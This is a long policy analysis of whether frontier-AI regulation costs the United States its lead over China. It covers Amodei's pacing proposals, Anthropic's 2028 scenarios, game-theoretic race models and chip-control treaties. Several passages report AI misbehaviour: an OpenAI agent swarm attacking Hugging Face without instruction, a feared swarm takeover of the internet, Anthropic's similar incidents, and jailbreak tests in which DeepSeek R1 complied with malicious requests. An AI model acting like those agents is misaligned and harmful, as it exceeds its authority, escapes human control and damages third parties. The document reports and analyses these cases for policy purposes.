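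OpenAI says in its British submission that researchers who want to start a company will compare the laws and costs of different countries. The British government adds that unclear copyright rules hurt small companies most because they can't afford to train models abroad. Even if a country keeps all its established developers, the company that would have led the field in ten years may therefore never be founded there.

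The claim that strict rules deter founders from starting companies is the hardest version to test, because nobody can count companies that were never started. Researchers can only compare how many founders start companies before and after a law, or in similar countries with different laws. The American state laws largely avoid deterring founders, because their revenue thresholds exempt a new company from most duties until it has succeeded. Europe's safety duties have no revenue threshold.

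### The safety form of the argument

People who think AI is very dangerous also have reason to worry about strict rules, because the world could end up less safe if the rules move the most advanced AI development to the country where developers take the least care. Dario Amodei made a similar point to Congress in 2023, warning that a pause in American development would only hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values" (quoted in Abiri).

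An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the chance that the first extremely powerful model leads its developer to cause a catastrophe is 2% if the developer is an unregulated American company, 1% if it is a regulated one and 5% if it is a careless foreign rival. Without rules, the rival has a 10% chance of building the model first, so the total risk is 2.3%. If rules raise the rival's chance to 50%, the total risk rises to 3%, even though the rules have halved the risk from American developers. If rules raise the rival's chance only to 20%, the total risk falls to 1.8%. In this example, the rules lower the total risk as long as the rival's chance stays below about a third.

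The safety form of this argument counts against rules that give up a lot of the lead for a little safety, but not against rules that make models much safer and delay them by a few weeks. It also assumes that the new leader would be less careful. That is plausible if China takes the lead, since Chinese law puts almost no binding duties on developers about catastrophic risk. It is less clear if an American developer moves abroad. If Anthropic moved to Singapore, for example, it would presumably take its safety researchers with it, although no law there would require it to follow their advice.

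The example also omits the danger from developers who trail the leader. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights within two weeks of launch, and American regulators had no direct way to stop it, as Axios notes. That danger exists whether or not the United States regulates its own companies.

Some supporters of regulation acknowledge part of this problem. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) makes an early and detailed case for safety standards, reporting duties and perhaps licences for frontier developers. It also warns against "overregulation and stymieing innovation" and lists the rapid spread of models among the main difficulties for regulators. If dangerous models spread easily, a licence that slows careful developers does not protect people from a model that a careless developer has released.

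### Abiri's reply

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, has written the most direct criticism of this argument, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice." He defines it as the belief that every month gained by moving faster does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. He argues that this belief rests on three assumptions, all of them wrong.

Abiri argues that leads in AI disappear within months, citing figures from Stanford's *AI Index*. On Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 in a year. Abiri's reasons include falling training costs, openly released models and researchers who change employers. He thinks it makes no sense to accept permanent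 risks for a temporary advantage.

Sacks could use the same figures to argue that if Chinese developers can close a gap in a year, a modest delay might be all they need to get ahead. The figures are old, and MMLU probably exaggerates how close China had come, because any gap shrinks when both sides approach full marks. American developers may not need a lasting lead if they can keep renewing a short one, as they have since 2023 according to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Abiri concedes that the sacrifice might be rational if one year of superiority brought decisive benefits, such as a breakthrough in defense. People who expect recursive self-improvement think a one-year lead could bring benefits that large.

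**Rules slow developers down.** Abiri replies that well-designed rules often speed companies up, but most of his evidence comes from other industries. Britain's financial regulator lets companies test new products under supervision, which cut the average time to authorisation by 40%. The median American drug review time fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. In AI, IBM reports that standards for recording where data came from cut its clearance time for outside data by 58%.

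None of these examples compares a regulated frontier developer with an unregulated one. The British and American cases show a good approval process beating a slower one. A 9.9-month drug review is a great improvement, but a review that long would still take more time than the entire lead Sacks thinks America has. The survey Abiri cites, in which investors asked for clearer regulation, was about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies. He also accepts that bad rules slow an industry down. The Dodd-Frank Act, for example, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hurt small banks most.

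His evidence from China is more relevant. Baidu had to hold back its chatbot, Ernie Bot, for about six months while regulators finished their security assessment, although most leading models later passed within weeks. So approval rules can cause serious delays, at least at first. But China's rules delayed a Chinese company, which weakens the claim that regulation would hold back only American developers.

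Abiri argues that racing to build the most powerful AI without rules makes even the winner less secure, contrary to the view that getting there first makes a country safer. He expects cheap disinformation and cyberattacks first, then AI that helps people make biological weapons, and eventually systems that nobody can control. Testing systems before release and labeling synthetic media would reduce some of these dangers, and deregulation would remove those safeguards. Being first is also worth less if rivals can copy or steal the model.

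Supporters of light rules can answer that American law wouldn't bind the people they fear most. A foreign propaganda unit can use a model that doesn't label its output. Abiri himself writes that rules in only one country will probably be inadequate, and he wants governments to act together. He makes a good case that every country would be better off if all of them regulated, but a weaker case that a country should go first when its rivals refuse. The case for going first is stronger for rules that make developers guard their models against theft, because those rules protect the country's lead as well as the public.

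### The speakers' interests

Many participants in this debate have money at stake. Sacks invests in AI. OpenAI warned about China in the same submission in which it asked for relief from 781 proposed state bills and protection from liability. In its British submission, it asked for a copyright exception that would make training data cheaper and easier to get.

Companies can also gain from regulation. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed letting the government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests, with penalties tied to global revenue. Sacks accuses companies that want such controls of "regulatory capture", or using the law to protect themselves from competitors. An established developer can afford tests that a new one can't. Employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft helped write *Frontier AI Regulation*.

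These interests are a good reason to look for independent evidence, but they don't show that anyone is wrong. A developer probably knows better than anyone else what a rule would cost it, but it also has a reason to exaggerate that cost.

### The facts that would settle it

The argument depends on six factual questions:

- How many months do strict rules cost a frontier developer, and do the delays add up from one model to the next?
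- Can a developer escape the rules by moving, and what would it lose?
- Could a less regulated country get enough chips to build frontier models?
- How far behind is China, and would it keep its pace if American developers slowed down? Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that America's advantage in compute is worth one to two years, which would allow much more delay than Sacks's figure.
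- Do researchers and founders choose where to work because of AI rules?
- Would a lead of a few months turn into a lasting advantage?

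## The view that a country can regulate its developers and still lead

Some people want strict rules and an American lead, and think the United States can have both. They argue that American companies lead because they have the most compute and money and employ many of the best researchers, and that a law requiring them to test their models takes none of that away. A rule may delay them by some weeks, but a rival with far fewer chips may be unable to catch up in that time.

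The sums involved support this view. OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised well over $100 billion, and *How to make AI safe—and free of America and China*, an Economist article in Hindustan Times, argues that no government could credibly try to catch up by spending much less. Tarun Chhabra, who heads national security policy at Anthropic, says in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that the race to the frontier is about power, talent and chips. He expects hardware to remain the American advantage "for the next several years".

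In *Las empresas de IA antiestadounidenses de Estados Unidos*, Yaqiu Wang and Nicholas Bequelin go further and argue that democratic oversight helps American companies beat Chinese ones. Hospitals, schools and police forces want AI systems whose decisions people can challenge, so rules on liability and testing might delay a product's release but speed up its adoption. That is plausible, but a hospital's trust helps a company train a stronger model only through the revenue it brings.

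People who hold this view disagree about whether the lead is big enough yet. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants to protect and widen it first, mainly by keeping chips and American models' outputs away from Chinese developers, and then use part of it for safety. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the AI governance institute GovAI, thinks the lead already exists and that people who want to enlarge it first will never be satisfied.

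### Amodei's plan to protect the lead and spend part of it

Amodei described the core of this plan in early 2025, soon after DeepSeek's cheap model startled investors. Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa* summarises it as keeping a two-year lead over China through export controls and using some of that time to build safeguards. He didn't think DeepSeek had made chips less important. In the original interview, ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, he said DeepSeek's model followed the field's usual fall in costs, roughly fourfold a year, and that developers would still spend much more to train stronger models.

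In September 2026 he published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which argues for slowing the rate at which models improve. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), two things had convinced him. AI had been advancing faster since the middle of the year, partly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being told to. He estimated that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet.

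The essay proposes three steps. First, developers let outside evaluators work inside the company with a desk, a badge and access like an employee's. The evaluators can publish what they find, and the company can remove sensitive information but not unflattering conclusions. Second, developers in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, which would require the American government to exempt them from antitrust law. Third, democracies negotiate with authoritarian governments. Kumari (2026) points out in *AI slow down* that Amodei isn't asking anyone to halt training.

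Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, so in the same essay he calls for measures against China. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports his view that the United States should "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" and act against smuggling and remote access. He also wants it to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models without permission. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* quotes his aim of a lead "as large as possible".

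Part 2 of the essay, published on November 30, sets out what a law should contain. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* lists five principles, which would apply only to frontier companies:

- Developers assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as when they release it, and they report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers check models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control. Regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use.
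- Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators access close to an employee's.
- A developer waits 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to advance the next ones, except for safety work. A qualified agency can extend the wait.
- The agency can block models that pass certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. Amodei doesn't say what the levels should be.

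Such a law would be stricter than anything Europe or the American states have passed. The power to block a training run comes close to the "FDA for AI" that David Sacks warned about, though Amodei also wants to beat China. The waiting period is Amodei's answer to recursive self-improvement, because it would give people time to study a new model before that model helps build its successor. Developers could presumably keep using their older models in the meantime.

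Anthropic has already tried some of this itself. It postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Amodei as saying that no security incident prompted the delay. The company now waits 14 days before letting a new frontier model do research on later ones. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, plans to add more than 100, and says it has fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. Amodei calls these measures experiments and doesn't promise to keep them, according to Diario TI.

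He also called the six-week delay "very substantial". According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), his reasons were that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that lead over China. But it is a much larger share of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI or Google, so American companies are best placed to benefit from the delay.

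### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, explains why the company thinks a large lead is within reach. *2028* argues that compute matters more than any other input, because a developer with more chips can run more experiments and so find more ways to improve its models. Anthropic expects this advantage to grow as AI does more of the research. The paper accepts that Chinese developers have excellent researchers and cheap energy, but argues that they have stayed close by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models. It says the United States and its allies could perhaps "lock in a 12-24 month lead" if they closed these routes.

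In the paper's good scenario, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028 and their lead is growing. When an American developer releases a major new model that year, China has nothing like it until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use that time to set rules for AI and repair weaknesses in their computer systems, and American companies supply most of the world.

In the bad scenario, Washington leaves the routes open or loosens its controls, and Chinese models trail by only a few months. China gains the advantage without ever having the best model, because it puts its models to use faster in its economy and armed forces and sells much of the world cheap, slightly weaker systems that run on older chips.

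In the bad scenario for 2028, the gap in model quality is much like the gap in 2026. In May 2026, Anthropic itself put the American lead at "at least several months". The company expects the same gap to matter more in 2028 because the models will be far more powerful. Its example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks, which it released to selected partners in April 2026. If a Chinese developer had built such a model first, the Chinese state could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone had time to prepare.

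The paper discusses gaining a lead much more than using it. Its three recommendations are to close the gaps in chip controls, stop distillation, and promote exports of American AI. None of them puts a safety duty on American developers. Amodei set out that half of the plan in his autumn essays.

### Whether a near tie makes developers less careful

Anthropic thinks a close race would weaken safety on both sides, because companies would feel pressure to release models sooner and skip careful testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. In the 2025 interview, Amodei called a tie a terrible dilemma, because the United States would have to worry both about what China was building and about being dominated by it.

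Governments do hesitate to regulate AI for fear of losing ground to rivals. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reports that President Trump called efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China eclipse the United States. But according to Kumari, Trump said at the time that America was ahead. He treated the lead as something to defend, and it didn't make him more willing to regulate.

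To show what is at stake, Anthropic cites evidence that Chinese developers take less care than American ones:

- As of 2025, only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers had published any results from safety evaluations. None had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body, tested DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a common jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the test.
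- An independent assessment published in April 2026 found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests about these weapons far more often than American frontier models.

The jailbreak result is the most striking, though it comes from one technique and a model from 2025. Chinese chatbots must pass a refusal test before launch, but a model can pass that test and still fail when someone deliberately attacks its safeguards.

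The count of published evaluations is weaker evidence because a developer can test a model without publishing the results, and Anthropic gives no comparable count for American companies. Anthropic also competes with the developers it criticises and chose which results to cite. Those results all predate Kimi K3 and its successor, so they may not describe China's best current models.

Safety also involves more than refusing dangerous requests. The attack on Hugging Face came from an American developer's agents. Amodei admits that Anthropic had similar but less serious incidents, which he blames partly on faulty training environments that the company failed to filter out. The best-known failures of control in 2026 therefore involved American developers, perhaps because they run more capable agents or disclose more of what goes wrong.

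Even if Chinese developers are less careful, that doesn't show that a near tie would make everyone less careful. They may publish little because no law requires more, or because they have small staffs. A better test would be whether developers in either country cut back on testing as the gap closed, and Anthropic offers no such evidence. If close rivals make developers careless, American companies are already close rivals of one another. A two-year lead over China wouldn't change that, so Amodei's plan also needs the limits that American companies would agree on or Congress would impose.

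The evidence gives a reason to care which country leads. A Chinese model with weak safeguards would be more dangerous if it were at the frontier than if it were a year behind. Many Chinese developers also release their models with open weights, which lets users remove any safeguards.

### Qian's argument that no lead is ever large enough

On a trip to Washington, Qian heard several people say that the United States needed stricter export controls and action against distillation so that it could get further ahead and then feel comfortable slowing down. She asked how far ahead would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and the policies implied that a larger lead was always better.

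Qian thinks this is why people keep raising the objection "but China" despite evidence that China is behind. When someone points out that Chinese models trail on general tests of ability, others bring up something else China is good at. She sorts these strengths into inputs to AI (talent, electricity and data) and uses of it (commercial success, the popularity of open models, and how widely people adopt them). For the inputs, she asks whether the strength would let China take the frontier during an American slowdown. Her answer for both talent and electricity is "not much".

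She notes, for example, that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of the power China consumes, and the country is still short of advanced chips. The claim about data has a similar flaw. Chinese surveillance produces enormous amounts of raw data, but China's industry for specialised training data is still young.

In Qian's view, people repeatedly mistake a government plan for an achievement, or one famous researcher's return to China for a general trend. Fear of losing makes them more willing to believe such evidence. If nobody addresses that fear, "get ahead first" becomes a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development.

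Some of the record supports her. Sacks's advice stayed the same when his estimate of the lead grew. In 2025 Amodei wanted a two-year lead, and in September 2026 he wanted the largest lead possible. The May paper estimates that good policy could achieve a lead of 12 to 24 months, but it doesn't say that 12 months would be enough to start regulating. It also says that calling the competition a "race" can wrongly suggest a finish line, and without one it is hard to say when a country is far enough ahead to slow down.

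In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which abilities America needs to lead in, by how much and for how long. He also asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when factories, energy and alliances matter too.

Qian's criticism fits the people she met in Washington better than it fits Amodei, who isn't waiting for a two-year lead. He wants a law now and has already delayed a model. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei responds to worries about China in Part 2 by saying that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is even larger. The two versions of this view are therefore closer in practice than they look, since supporters of both would regulate today and differ mainly on how much depends on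 holding China back.

Qian's argument also can't show that the present lead of seven months is enough. Officials may be right that it is too short even if they can't say how long a lead they need. Whether it is enough depends on how much the rules delay American developers and on whether China slows when America does. ChinaTalk concludes that China largely would, and that the United States could therefore regulate without first reaching an agreement with it. A government that took Qian seriously could name a figure in advance, such as the measured gap below which it would relax a waiting period, and officials would then have to defend that figure.

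### Chip controls and cooperation with China

Chinese officials reacted angrily to Amodei's September essay. The foreign ministry said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the governance of AI, and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a Cold War playbook full of measures to contain China, according to The Korea Times. Western critics had said something similar. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* described his June 2026 essay as a plan for democracies to wall themselves off from autocracies. If Amodei eventually needs China's help, denying it chips now may make that help harder to get.

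The New Indian Express column *Who gets to set AI's speed?* develops this objection with a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI. In the model, two rivals choose whether to race or pause. Their choices depend on the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and how sure they are that there is a prize to win. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it. The columnist thinks Amodei expects this outcome and wants to prevent it with export controls. In the model, however, the follower stops racing when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, and cutting its chip supply doesn't have that effect.

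A model this simple can't settle the matter. Even if chip controls don't change what China wants, they might slow its sprint enough to make it fail. But the columnist has found a real imbalance in the essay, which by his count has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

Anthropic takes the opposite view, that talks with China go best when America is far ahead and has leverage. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, also wants leverage, but argues that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He would threaten throttling to reach a mutual deal. Amodei wants safety talks while keeping the export controls, which gives China less reason to agree.

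The record so far doesn't favour either side. Amodei said in 2025, when the controls were already in force, that China had shown little interest in American safety proposals. The controls hadn't produced cooperation, but nobody knows whether China would have been more interested without them.

Washington may not enforce the strong export controls that Amodei's bargain requires. NDTV reports that Trump has been willing to sell China some fairly advanced Nvidia chips, and that China can retaliate by restricting rare earths, which American weapons makers need. In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* judged that the most likely outcome was a middle path between trading the controls away and enforcing them robustly. Making safety rules conditional on strong controls could therefore delay the rules for a long time.

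### Anthropic's interest in the rules

Anthropic would gain from many of the policies it recommends. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive called for a slower pace. The leading company has the most to gain if everyone slows down together. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, shares Sacks's worry about regulatory capture. According to Freedom Bunker, he adds that Amodei does not say who would control the officials with the power to block a model.

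Chip controls and action against distillation hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors and do Anthropic little harm, so its support for them is weak evidence that they are good policy. The waiting period, the outside evaluators and the power to block a training run, however, would restrict Anthropic itself. Amodei also opposes a federal law that would override stricter state laws or protect developers from lawsuits, though an American company seeking only protection would want both. Small companies would be exempt, but one that caught up with Anthropic would then have to meet the same requirements with less money.

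### Whether developers would spend the lead on safety

A lead gives developers time, but nothing makes them use it for safety. After the September essay, Infobae observed that Anthropic's only unilateral promise was to let outsiders watch it, and that any actual slowing depended on others. The November delay partly answers this criticism. But both Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing frontier models during the autumn, as the Bulgarian news site Actualno reports in *Страх от загуба на контрол* ("Fear of losing control"). Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in the same month it announced the delay, and only then put further general releases on hold.

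Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. In September, one of its managers had said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. If Anthropic waits and Google doesn't, the United States keeps its lead but gets little of the safety that waiting was meant to provide. Amodei accepts this. He says nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and he wants Congress to pass rules that bind all of them.

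Mowshowitz doubts that even this would be enough, because Anthropic is helping to drive the race it wants to slow. Amodei argues that a leading company can set an example, because adopting a safety practice helps Anthropic recruit people, and its competitors then copy the practice to keep up. Mowshowitz replies that a company could set the same example from second place.

Congress has passed no binding law on frontier safety, even though the United States leads in AI. Three states have passed such laws, the first when Sacks thought China was only months behind. The size of the lead therefore explains little about who has regulated so far. Politicians who wanted rules passed them without waiting for a larger lead, while the Trump administration cited the same lead as a reason to refuse them.

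## The view that only common rules solve the problem

A third view holds that no country can secure careful AI development through its own laws, because the danger comes from rivalry between countries. Each government relaxes its rules for fear that the other will, and both end up with less safety than either wanted. Its supporters want rival governments to agree on the same minimum rules, or to restrict something every developer needs, such as advanced chips, to those who follow the rules.

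### A model of an AI race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, put this argument into a short mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, under these assumptions:

- Each team has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called μ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
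- A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins.
- Only the winner's safety matters. If it is 0.7, the AI works with a probability of 70% and causes a disaster with a probability of 30%.
- A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity", which runs from 0 (it doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

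Suppose country A has a skill of 0.9 and country B has 0.6, and each country's score is its skill minus its safety level. If A chooses a safety level of 0.8 and B chooses 0.4, their scores are 0.1 and 0.2. B wins because its safety level is 0.4 below A's, which more than makes up for its 0.3 shortfall in skill. If B chooses 0.6 instead, its safety level is only 0.2 below A's, and A wins. The less skilled country wins only if the gap in safety is larger than the gap in skill.

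Now suppose that each country knows the other's skill and that enmity is 0.5. If A chooses a safety level of 0.8 and B stays behind, B can expect half of 0.8, or 0.4. B can expect almost 0.5 if it wins by cutting its own safety to just under 0.5, so it does. A can prevent this by lowering its safety to 0.6, where B gains nothing by cutting its own. A then still wins the race, but with a 40% chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead in skill divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

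The model contains no laws, but it is easy to add them by setting a minimum level of safety.

| Rules | Winner | Chance of disaster | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | 40% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Only A must keep its safety at 0.8 or more | B | 50% | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Both must keep their safety at 0.5 or more | A | 20% | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The common rule is better for both countries than no rules, even though B loses the race either way. It also works with a lower minimum safety level than the law that binds only A. Once B's safety can't go below 0.5, A can raise its safety to almost 0.8 and still win. But B does best when only A has rules, so it has a reason to praise A's law without copying it.

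In this example, a very strict law in one country surprisingly makes disaster less likely than no rules at all. If A alone must be completely safe, it loses the lead, but B can win with a safety level of almost 0.7, so the chance of disaster is about 30%.

The model doesn't show that only common rules work. If A's lead is at least as large as the enmity between the countries, A can be completely safe without any agreement, which is roughly what Dario Amodei hopes a large lead would allow. If enmity is 1, B gets nothing from A's success and so has no reason to sign an agreement. The case for common rules is strongest when the lead is short and the rivals would still rather see each other succeed than suffer a disaster. But nobody can measure the real American lead in these units, and a real race may have no single finish line.

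### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that information can make the race more dangerous. The table shows the chance of disaster their formulas give when μ is 2, which means skill varies over a range twice as wide as safety does.

| Teams | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
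| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and so does a strong team that can see a rival close behind. Reducing enmity between teams lowers the risk, and having fewer teams usually does too. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust, merging projects and making agreements that stop teams from undercutting one another.

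In their model, the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. A parameter called decisiveness sets how much a small lead matters. When decisiveness is 1, a country whose score is 0.1 higher wins 52% of the time. At 6, it wins 65% of the time, and at 50 it nearly always wins.

Luck usually makes the race safer, because cutting safety then does less to improve a country's chance of winning. Luck also changes how information about rivals affects safety. Countries compete less when they learn they are far apart, and cut corners when they learn they are close. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, the race is safer if countries know each other's skill when decisiveness, meaning how little luck affects the outcome, is below 6. Above 6, that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. They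 think decisiveness is probably high when a new technology builds on an earlier version. That describes recent AI models fairly well, so published benchmark scores showing China close behind the United States might encourage both countries to hurry.

Two historical cases illustrate both effects in the model, but they don't test it, since other examples might fit less well. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4. When Sputnik publicly showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space, the United States sped up and launched a satellite four months later.

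Emery-Xu and his co-authors also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The race then becomes more dangerous, because each country bears all the disadvantages of its own caution but shares the benefits with its rival. This version is closer to AI in 2026, when developers behind the frontier also release powerful models.

### When rivals hold back without a treaty

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can speed up or slow down their AI development at any time and respond to each other. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. Whenever the leading company's AI gets ahead of that knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

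Both companies race if the risk is low, but if it is high, the leader stops at some point and waits for safety knowledge or its rival to catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can last, depending on what each company expects of the other. Talks could help most in this middle case, because a company that expects restraint has a reason to show it. The follower keeps racing until it catches up, even when the leader holds back, so continued Chinese progress during an American slowdown wouldn't prove that cooperation had failed.

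Danger alone doesn't always make companies stop developing AI. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) considers a case in which a company that stops is still exposed to the risk from what it has already built. Even a severe risk then can't stop the race unless further progress increases that risk. Higher risk can even prolong the race, since companies with little future left to protect have less to lose. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a pause lowers the risk because safety knowledge catches up in the meantime. Governments that want a pause therefore need safety research to make progress during it.

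### How countries compete through AI law

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe AI regulation as a game between governments and companies. A government decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply or try to evade the rules. If they evade them, the government can extend its enforcement abroad or tolerate the evasion. A company that finds the rules too costly can leave the market. When many countries play this game at once, it can end in four ways:

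- Multiple local regimes: each country writes its own rules and accepts some evasion. This works best when compliance is cheap.
- Harmonization: differing rules become so costly that governments align them or recognise each other's. Governments have done this to some extent with the review of large mergers.
- The "Brussels Effect": one large market regulates early and strictly, and companies follow its rules everywhere. Apple did this with USB-C chargers after the EU required them.
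- Fragmentation: countries insist on separate AI systems and accept the loss of scale.

*AI regulation* (Lancieri et al., 2025) argues that governments have to trade off the risk of companies exploiting looser rules elsewhere against the cost of splitting up the market. It predicts "strategic fragmentation", in which countries set their own policies on matters such as compute and cooperate mostly within groups of similar countries. The paper was written before any American state had passed a frontier law. It says American deregulation encourages companies to move to the United States, a description that still fits federal policy.

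A group of allied countries with the same rules could stop developers from playing its members off against one another, but a rival outside the group could still overtake them. Preventing that would require both the United States and China to accept the rules, and Lancieri and his co-authors consider global harmonization unlikely in the short to medium term.

United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* proposes a more modest form of cooperation. Countries would recognise each other's safety certificates, and developers would need auditable records of how they trained and tested a model before they could sell it. The article warns that developers might move to countries with looser rules, but it doesn't name any that have done so.

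### Chips only for countries with certified rules

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, wants to make careless development harder as well as less tempting. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which only countries with certified frontier regulation could import large quantities of the most advanced AI chips.

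Belfield borrows the design from nuclear treaties. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks whether countries follow safeguards, and members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty may not export nuclear material to countries that fail the check. Under his plan, a new International AI Agency would set standards for frontier regulation and check that countries enforce them. Chip-producing countries would refuse to sell chips to a country that didn't comply, and could resume sales once it did.

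In the race model, this would tie skill to safety. A country that cut its safety standards would lose chips and fall behind in skill, so what it saved on safety might no longer be enough to win. It would also deal with "compute havens", Belfield's term for countries that attract developers with weak rules as tax havens attract money with low taxes. Such a country couldn't get the chips to fill its data centers.

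Belfield has practical reasons to think the agreement could work. A few allies (the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea) control the chip supply chain, so the agreement could start without most other countries. Chips go out of date within a few years, so a country can't stockpile enough to ignore the rules for long. The agreement would cover less than 1% of high-end chips, so it wouldn't affect phones or ordinary computers.

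He would introduce it in stages. Producers would first give each advanced chip an identity number and report every transfer to a registry, which could begin with reports from just six companies. Auditors would then check the records at random, so that a missing chip could be traced to its last registered holder. Later chips would have built-in security features, including one that could show roughly where a chip is by timing how long it takes to answer a message. Producers would withhold chips from countries without certified rules only in the final stage.

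Belfield admits that the plan would encourage smuggling, and that importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it. The plan also depends on frontier AI continuing to need enormous amounts of compute. A more awkward problem is that Trump has since revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Without a federal frontier law, the United States, the most important country in the plan, would probably fail the plan's test.

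### The talks between the United States and China

The US and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026, when Xi Jinping visited Washington, to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical. The American one calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and says the next exchange will happen "by" November, while the Chinese one says "in" November. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

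Describing the talks on November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he didn't say whether the incident channel was working yet.

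Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control. Trump told the wider summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The next day he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what these would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. He also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*.

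The most specific result concerns weapons. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that a human should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI shouldn't carry out major military actions on its own. VOA reports that no written statement from the meeting included the agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

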